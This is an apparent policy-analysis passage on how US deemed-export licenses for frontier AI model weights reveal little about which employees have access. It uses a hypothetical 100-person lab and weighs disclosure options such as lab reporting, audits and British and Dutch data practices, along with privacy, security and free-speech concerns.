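6. **The outsider can read the file.** This almost always fails because of ECRA's confidentiality clause, unless the company publishes the license itself.

A license that an outsider manages to read is fairly good evidence that an employer wanted to show controlled technology to someone and that BIS agreed. It permits that release but does not certify that the person is trustworthy. A missing license is much weaker evidence, because a failure at any of the six steps would explain it.

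### One lab under three sets of rules

A hypothetical American lab has 100 permanent employees who can access the unpublished weights of its best model, which took more than 10^26 operations to train. Sixty are US citizens, 15 have green cards and three are refugees or have asylum. The other 22 are foreign persons under the EAR: nine Chinese citizens, seven Indian, five British and one Iranian.

The assumptions most favorable to the records as evidence are that all 100 have received a copy of the weights, that the lab applies for every license it needs and that BIS approves every application.

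| Rules | Licenses for the 22 foreign persons | Licenses for the other 78 | What an outsider might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, if BIS had enforced it | Probably 1 | 0 | Only one foreign national has the weights |
| The June 2026 order, if it had covered this lab and lasted | 22 | 0 | Only 22 people have the weights |
| December 2026 | Probably 0 | 0 | No foreign national has the weights |

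Under 4E091, the one license would have been for the Iranian. The employee exclusion freed the other 21, including the nine Chinese citizens, from the worldwide requirement, but it probably did not extend to the separate anti-terrorism control. BIS would have reviewed only the Iranian, though an outsider who heard about the license might think it had reviewed all 22 and worried about one. If he had become a Canadian citizen before he joined the lab, there would have been no licenses, and the same 100 people would have had the weights.

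An order like the one Anthropic received would have required a license for each of the 22 foreign nationals, whatever their country. Someone who compared this with the single license under 4E091 might think the lab had given 21 more foreign nationals access, when only the rules had changed. If one of the British engineers then received a green card, the number of licenses required would fall to 21 without anyone losing access.

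Of the 100 people at the imaginary lab, 40 are not citizens, and the lab has licenses for 22 of them. It doesn't need licenses for the other 18, because they have green cards, refugee status or asylum. Press reports could add to an outsider's confusion about this. Fortune (2026) wrote that the June order covered Anthropic's "own non-citizen employees". A reader who took this literally would expect the lab to have 40 licenses and might accuse it of 18 violations.

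In practice, BIS might not have issued any of the 22 licenses in time, and its files could have contained only undecided applications. The real order lasted 18 days, and BIS took an average of 62 days to decide an application in 2025.

In December 2026 the lab probably needs no BIS license to share the weights with any of the 100. It would have to check the Iranian's case more carefully, since US sanctions on Iran are separate from the EAR, but permission under those sanctions would not be a deemed-export license. A lab whose 100 people were all American citizens would have no licenses either, so an outsider could not tell the two labs apart by counting licenses. The lack of licenses also would not show that the first lab keeps foreign nationals away from its weights or that it is breaking the law.

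The government may also influence access to a model without licensing anyone. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If officials restrict access through this framework, the restrictions may not appear in BIS's licensing records.

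None of the three counts includes the other 78 people. One of them might be a Chinese citizen with a green card, and another might be an American who is deeply in debt and would sell the weights. BIS has no reason to license either person, so its deemed-export files contain nothing about how the lab screened them. To judge how well the lab protects its weights, an outsider needs information about all 100 people.

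### What a lab or an auditor could disclose

The simplest improvement is for the lab to publish the number of people who have access beside the number of licenses. In December 2026, the imaginary lab could state that 100 people can reach the weights, that 22 of them are foreign persons, and that none of the 22 needs a license because the weights are EAR99. It could add that it screens all 100 in the same way. Publishing these figures would be far more informative than reporting "no licenses", and it is the only one of these methods that could easily cover the 78 people who are not foreign persons.

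However, an outsider would have to trust the lab not to leave out a license, count only some of its models, or define access so narrowly that the total excludes contractors.

BIS could confirm the license figures to an independent auditor, with the lab's consent. The auditor would send BIS the lab's list of licenses, and BIS would answer only whether the list was complete. Consent alone would probably not be enough, because the confidentiality clause would also require the Secretary of Commerce to find that the confirmation was in the national interest, unless Congress changed the law.

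The lab could get much of the same benefit without BIS's help. An employee could log in to SNAP-R, the online licensing system, in front of the auditor and show the lab's applications and BIS's decisions. The auditor would still need to make sure the lab had no second account, perhaps under a subsidiary's name.

Either check would show only that the lab had reported its licenses honestly, not whether it should have applied for more. To learn that, the auditor would have to read the access logs, see what each foreign person had received and check how the lab had classified it. This would take more work but would test the steps where licensing records are most likely to be misleading.

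### How Britain and the Netherlands publish license data

The government could also publish totals across all employers, broken down by technology and nationality. Britain already publishes similar data for exports. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls* guidance describes data on every decision since 2008 to issue, refuse or revoke a license. The unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports 2,594 standard licenses issued, 110 refused and one revoked in the first quarter of 2026.

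The unit sorts licenses by destination and by "control entry", a code much like an ECCN. In 2025, for example, it issued 226 licenses under 0E001, for technology related to nuclear materials, facilities and equipment. China was the destination for 622 standard licenses of all kinds, second to the United States with 637.

Britain protects companies' secrets by describing each item in standard phrases from an internal list. If a company exports a replacement part for a sporting shotgun, the published description is "components for sporting shotguns", with no design details. BIS could do the same for deemed exports, with phrases such as "technology for designing advanced chips".

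The British data have some of the same weaknesses as American license files. They leave out cases where officials decided the exporter needed no license. Some of the licenses have expired, and exporters never used others.

Exporters' habits can also distort the totals. The value of British standard licenses fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, but British exports did not fall by nine-tenths. The Export Control Joint Unit warns that some companies apply for much more than they expect to ship, to avoid exceeding their limits. An AI lab might similarly apply for every foreign engineer who could join a project, which would raise the number of licenses without anyone gaining access to new technology.

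In Britain, a company that meets published conditions can register to use an "open general" license, which resembles an American license exception. The government counts these registrations, and there were 1,590 in 2025. If BIS required employers to register before they used an exception for a deemed export, it could publish a similar count, which would give outsiders some evidence about releases that need no individual license.

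The Netherlands goes further than Britain in one respect by issuing monthly reports on dual-use exports, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Reporting practices with regard to military and dual-use goods*. Broekstukken (2021), a Dutch blog that follows the arms trade, says the entries give a license's date, end use, value and control code with a minimal description, but name neither the exporter nor the recipient. It criticizes this in the case of an export to Myanmar because readers could not tell whether the equipment was for a telephone company or the army.

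For deemed exports, omitting the recipient's name would be an advantage, since the recipient is a private individual. But if BIS also omitted the employer, outsiders could not connect an entry with a particular lab. Totals that omit employers are more useful for judging BIS than for judging a lab, since they would not show, for example, whether Anthropic or OpenAI employs any of the recipients.

Both countries' reports also cover exports to a destination. They are good precedents for publishing license data without revealing trade secrets, but not for publishing the nationalities of people who work inside the country.

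### What the United States has already disclosed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once planned to publish totals drawn from license applications. The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power companies could export to most countries, and BIS intended to add up the purchase orders in applications and publish how much of each country's allowance remained. The plan suggests that BIS did not see the confidentiality clause as an obstacle to publishing such totals.

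Congress made the same distinction in a 2025 act that requires yearly reports on applications involving listed organizations. The reports must include aggregate statistics on license applications (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to a bill summary reprinted by OurCongress, these statistics are exempt from the secrecy that covers everything else.

A committee can also make details public. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) cites his authority under ECRA, although the statute refers to a determination by the full committee. BIS had received applications for about 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. It approved 880,000,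 or about 26 percent, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026).

This is the strongest recent precedent for disclosure, since it involved named companies and a current policy. But it concerned goods, and the decision was political. Outsiders cannot rely on a committee to release such information regularly, or to choose the cases most informative about access at AI labs.

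### A federal audit with a public summary

Federal auditors could check a lab's access records against BIS's files and publish only the results, without anyone's name or nationality. They might report that 22 foreign persons at the lab had received the weights of its best model, and that the lab had correctly concluded that none of them needed a license.

An audit could test whether companies apply for licenses when they should, which a count of licenses cannot. In 2011, GAO recommended a similar check on a sample of visa holders, but Commerce never carried it out. GAO mainly examines federal agencies, so it would probably need a lab's cooperation or records that BIS obtained for it. The results would also go out of date as the lab hired people and trained new models.

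| Method | What an outsider would learn about the imaginary lab in December 2026 | Does it cover the other 78? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes its figures | How many people have the weights, and that none has a license | Yes, if the lab includes them |
| BIS confirms the figures to an auditor | That the lab has not hidden a license | No |
| BIS publishes totals | Nothing about this lab in particular | No |
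| Federal auditors publish a summary | Whether any of the 22 should have had a license | Only if the auditors look beyond export law |

For a particular lab, published figures checked by an independent auditor seem the most useful. Publishing them would not require a new law, and they would be based on the people who have access. A federal audit would be more credible but harder to arrange.

### Privacy and nationality

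Small counts can identify people. If the imaginary lab published licenses by nationality under the June order, a row reading "Iran: 1" would point to one man whom all his colleagues know. Even if the lab removed that row, a reader could add the nine Chinese, seven Indian and five British licenses, subtract the sum from the total of 22 and find the missing one.

The lab could avoid this by using larger groups. China and Iran are both under US arms embargoes, so the lab could report 10 licenses for citizens of embargoed countries and 12 for everyone else. National totals would have the same problem. GAO found about 660 license holders a year in its 2011 audit. If BIS sorted that many people by ten technologies and ten countries, the average group would contain fewer than seven people, and many would contain one or none.

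Larger groups protect individuals but do not prevent stigma. A table that counts only foreign nationals suggests that they are the danger, although the 78 people it leaves out could copy the same weights. It might also encourage a lab to hire fewer Chinese researchers to make its figures look better, which could violate laws against discrimination by citizenship or national origin. The June order had already pressured companies to look into nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's advice to them showed.

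This is a serious objection to publishing nationalities lab by lab, but a much weaker one to publishing the total number of people with access and how the lab screens them. That information would also be more relevant to theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights can leak them.

### Security

Publishing names would be dangerous as well as intrusive. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of people with access to the weights to decide whom to bribe or whose family to threaten, whereas the total number of people with access, such as 100, would be of little use to it.

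Confidential disclosures can also leak. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes a warning that if the yearly reports to Congress leaked, a company could perhaps sue, but its reputation would already have suffered. A lab might have the same worry about opening its files to an auditor. It could reduce the risk by letting the auditor read them on the lab's computers and take away only the totals.

### Free speech

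A law that forced labs to publish their figures, unlike voluntary publication, could be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Coleman (2026), in a presentation to Kentucky legislators, cited *NetChoice v. Bonta* for the point that courts often strike down requirements to make subjective, editorial or overly burdensome disclosures. A requirement to state how many licenses a lab holds should be easier to defend than a requirement to assess how risky its foreign employees are, because the number is factual and the lab already knows it.

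Labs could also challenge the licenses themselves, if courts regard weights as speech. The main precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or a paper about it. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

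Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because people can't read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limits on transferring weights regulate what the weights do, since weights generally express nothing, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but thinks any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections.

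Free-speech protections for model weights could make licensing decisions more visible. When the government requires a license for speech, courts generally expect clear standards, prompt decisions and a chance to appeal to a judge. If BIS had to meet those conditions, it would have to explain its refusals well enough for a lab to contest them, and some of its reasoning would end up in public court records.
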